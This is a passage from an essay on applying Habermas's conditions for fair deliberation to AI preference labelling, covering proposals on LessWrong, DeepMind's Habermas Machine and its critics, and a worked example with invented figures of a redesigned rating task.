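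The same language model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased towards habits it had encouraged, though a second model and human checks supported them. A further concern is that a developer who used this method with raters would be letting an AI influence them before they had heard from each other. People who used the chatbot changed their opinions after reflecting, while the others changed theirs after the group discussion.

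### Proposals to apply the conditions to the model

Two proposals on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI safety, would apply Habermas's conditions to the AI model instead of its raters. *A Habermasian Framework for AI Superalignment* would train a model to make decisions that it could justify in a fair dialogue with everyone affected. Sub-agents with different perspectives would debate inside the model, and auditors would measure it with an "Argumentative Integrity Score", a "Perspective Inclusion Index" and a "User Agency Metric". The other proposal would have a model check its own messages against the ideal speech situation, partly by predicting whether the user would find them manipulative.

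One reader found the first proposal too abstract. Another asked what goals the system in the second proposal would actually have and how anyone could make sure it had them. A third objected that the ideal speech situation can't be achieved, and the second proposal's author replied that a system could still strive for it.

Both proposals also need someone to judge whether the people affected would accept a justification. If raters judge this, their labels can be biased like any others. If the model does it by simulating those people, a simulation replaces the real discussion that Habermas thought was required. Simulated discussions can also end in agreement too easily, a problem the first proposal lists among its open questions as "degenerate consensus". Anthis and colleagues first had their agents draft policy statements, and in all 1,000 discussions the agents agreed by the earliest possible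 stopping point. The researchers then had the agents divide a budget instead, because they wanted disagreements that would last.

### The Habermas Machine

The most thoroughly tested attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It writes statements that people with opposing views can endorse. About five people each write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements, a reward model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The participants, who never talk to each other directly, then rank the leading statements themselves, write criticisms of the winner and rank a set of revised versions.

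The researchers trained the Habermas Machine's reward model on participants' rankings and its drafting model on statements that participants had rated highly. Anything that influenced these preference labels could therefore affect the machine's statements. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| The machine's statement or one by a human mediator | Participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
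| The revised statement or the original | Participants preferred the revised one 64–68% of the time |
| Share of groups all on one side of the issue, before and after | 22.8% and 38.6% in the first cohort |
| Gap between the larger and smaller side | Grew by about 8 percentage points on average |
| The same gap when people only read and rated each other's opinions | No change |
| Weight of minority opinions, held by 29% of people on average | 0.29 in original statements, 0.36 in revised ones |

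The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Their statements averaged 105 words, compared with 126 for the machine's, though participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The method may matter more than the AI, because people's opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won.

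Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, objects to a machine that generates consensus. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy as speakers. A reward model trained on someone's rankings treats her endorsement of a statement the same way whether its reasons convinced her, it was vague enough to cover her own view, or she wanted to finish.

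*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) adds that the design confines people to writing and evaluating opinions in private. This departs seriously from Habermas's idea of equal voice, which includes the right to question what anyone else asserts, because participants here can question only the machine's summary. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) describes AI participation tools more generally as improved surveys.

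Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair summary without sharing every view in it. This is a good defence of the statements, but it doesn't make endorsement a good measure of deliberation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) accepts that maximising endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland statements. Volpe's objection seems right about what the machine optimises, but it matters less if people use the machine only to draft proposals they can reject.

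The 2026 paper also discusses fairness. If the reward model predicts some people's rankings less accurately, for instance because they write in non-standard English, their votes count for less in practice. One remedy would be to let participants see and correct the predictions. For larger groups, the researchers suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages that anyone can inspect.

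Like the DQI, the Habermas Machine cannot check sincerity. It relies on people stating their real opinions, and the researchers warn that some participants could learn to manipulate the result after using it repeatedly. Minorities also have no guarantee in any particular discussion, since the weight of 0.36 is only an average. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues for voting rules that provide such a guarantee. Under one of these rules, 30% of a group could block roughly the 30% of statements they liked least.

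### Raters who discuss before they label

There is little direct evidence on what happens when raters exchange reasons before labelling chatbot answers, and the nearest cases come from other kinds of labelling. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), people labelled sentences for ableism and discussed their choices. Their agreement rose over several rounds from worse than chance to moderate, but the researchers also changed the categories between rounds, so the discussion may not have caused the improvement. The annotators felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" in a group and chose "unrelated" instead. Some agreement after discussion may therefore come from people avoiding answers they would find awkward to defend.

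Agreement can also rise because people have seen the expected answer. In *DeliChess* (2026), twelve people learned to label messages from groups solving chess puzzles. Their labels matched a reference key 65.4% of the time at first and 92.3% after they saw the key and revised their work. *DeliChess* warns against treating the second figure as independent agreement.

The two coders who tested the DQI used a better procedure. Each coded every speech alone and wrote down reasons. They then met to discuss their disagreements and settled on a code only when both were convinced. They calculated their rate of agreement using their codes from before the meeting, so the discussion couldn't inflate it.

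### Where the requirements conflict

Telling raters that their answers will train an AI can change those answers, as the ultimatum game experiments suggest. This is a problem mainly when the developer wants an ordinary reaction, such as whether a joke is funny. People who know they are teaching a model may mark down a joke that made them laugh. Disclosure doesn't have to cover every detail, however. Developers can tell raters that some pairs will appear twice without saying which ones.

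Discussion can give raters better reasons, but it also makes their labels less independent. If raters discuss in groups of m and labels within a group then correlate at ρ, n labels are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 raters in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, this is 300 / 3 = 100. The margin of error around an even split grows from about 6 percentage points to 10. This is worth accepting if someone in the discussion points out an invented citation that had misled most of the raters. It isn't worth it if each group just follows its most confident member.

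Having many groups discuss the same question helps distinguish these cases. Tessler and colleagues did this in an online citizens' assembly, where groups drawn from a representative sample of 200 people considered the same nine questions. They found some evidence that opinions moved in the same direction across groups on five of the questions. If confident individuals had caused the changes, the groups would probably have moved in different directions. A biased mediator could also have moved every group the same way, but the researchers looked for this and found no evidence.

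Clear instructions reduce confusion, but they can also impose the developer's view. Telling raters to imagine that the user is a stranger clarifies what they are being asked, but if people disagree about whether the chatbot should be balanced, telling raters to prefer balanced answers decides the matter for them. To find out how much an instruction matters, the developer can leave it out for a random half of the raters and compare the two groups' ratings. The comparison won't show whether the instruction clarified the question or steered the answer, so the developer should also ask people on both sides of the dispute whether they think the wording is fair.

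Freedom to refuse conflicts with inclusion, because the people who refuse may differ from those who stay. Higher pay would persuade more people to take part, but it would also make leaving harder for those who need the money most. The developer can reduce this conflict by paying the full fee even to people who leave early, if it accepts that some will collect the fee without finishing the work.

### One redesigned task

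Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat. Answer A presents the main arguments on both sides without taking a side. Answer B argues that eating meat is usually wrong and explains why. A developer wants to know which answer adults in one country think a chatbot should give. The figures below are invented.

Before recruiting anyone, the developer publishes its target, the share of adults who would choose each answer if they knew what the labels were for and had discussed the question with others. It also states what it will do with each possible result, including a tie. It then invites 3,000 randomly chosen adults, and 900 take part. It can report refusals by age and region, but it doesn't know how many of those who refused were vegetarians. The population also excludes users in other countries, and animals, which have the most at stake in the answer, can't take part in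 a discussion.

A separate panel from the same population, including farmers and vegetarians, chooses the wording. It rejects "Which answer is more balanced?" because that favours A, and settles on "Which answer should a chatbot give to someone who asks this?" Raters can also object to the wording, and the developer publishes its replies. Zaghouani proposes allowing each participant three challenges per round, rising towards five for people from the smallest groups. Nobody has tested this scheme, which departs from strictly equal treatment to make minorities harder to ignore.

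Every rater gets the same fee whatever she answers, and keeps it if she leaves. Before she starts, she is told who is paying for the work, that the labels will train a chatbot, and how much each person's label will count. A short quiz checks that she has understood. She works alone and chooses answer A, answer B or "equally good", or declines to answer. She can also add a reason. Half the raters see A first. A few unrelated pairs with one clearly better answer are included to catch people who aren't reading.

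Twenty people leave at this point. The developer randomly assigns half of the remaining 880 to discuss the question in groups of five. The other half spend the same time alone, reading reasons that other raters wrote. Everyone then answers again in private.

| | A | B | Equally good, or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters, before | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| After reading reasons alone | 53% | 34% | 13% |
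| After discussion | 43% | 45% | 12% |

After discussion, A's share is 10 points lower than among people who only read. If labels within a group correlate at 0.3, the 440 labels from discussion are equivalent to about 200 independent ones, and the margin of error on this difference is about 8 points, so discussion probably changed some answers. The developer would have recorded a clear win for A if it had measured only the first round, but A and B are now too close to separate. It therefore has to follow the plan it announced for a tie, such as training the chatbot to ask users whether they want an overview or an argument.

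The experiment can't show whether good reasons or persuasive speakers changed people's minds. The developer could score how fully raters justify their views in comments before and after discussion, but a rater may give fuller reasons for a view she adopted to fit in. Answering in private reduces the pressure to conform but doesn't remove it.

| Requirement | What the developer publishes | Status |
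|---|---|---|
| Defined population and refusal rates | 3,000 invited, 2,100 refused and 20 left | Met, but nobody can verify what those who refused thought |
| Known weights | One person, one label per round | Met for weights, but traded off for influence during discussion |
| Contestable criteria | Objections and replies | Met if an outsider can check that the list is complete |
| Pay independent of the answer | The payment rule and an audit of payments | Met |
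| Option to abstain | How many people declined to answer in each round | Met |
| Sincerity | Answers and reasons from both rounds | Cannot be verified |
| Freedom to leave | The terms, and later invitations to those who left | Met for penalties, but financial need is hard to verify |
| Disclosed purpose | The opening screen and quiz results | Met, but traded off against learning people's uninformed reactions |
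| Independent labels | First-round answers, reported separately | Met in the first round, traded off in the second |

The developer should also publish how much power the result has. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) provides a scale for this and a system card for reporting how well a democratic process works. At level 0 the company decides alone, and at level 1 the public's view informs its decision. At level 2 the company implements the result unless it uses a veto procedure fixed in advance, and at level 3 the result is binding. At the next level the process can also start automatically, and at the highest it governs itself. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles for a model. Their input informed the company's work, as at level 1, and one clause was later used to train a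 deployed model.

If the developer in the meat example says it only consulted the public, level 1 is enough. If it says the public decided, it needs at least level 3, because at any lower level it could overrule the public.
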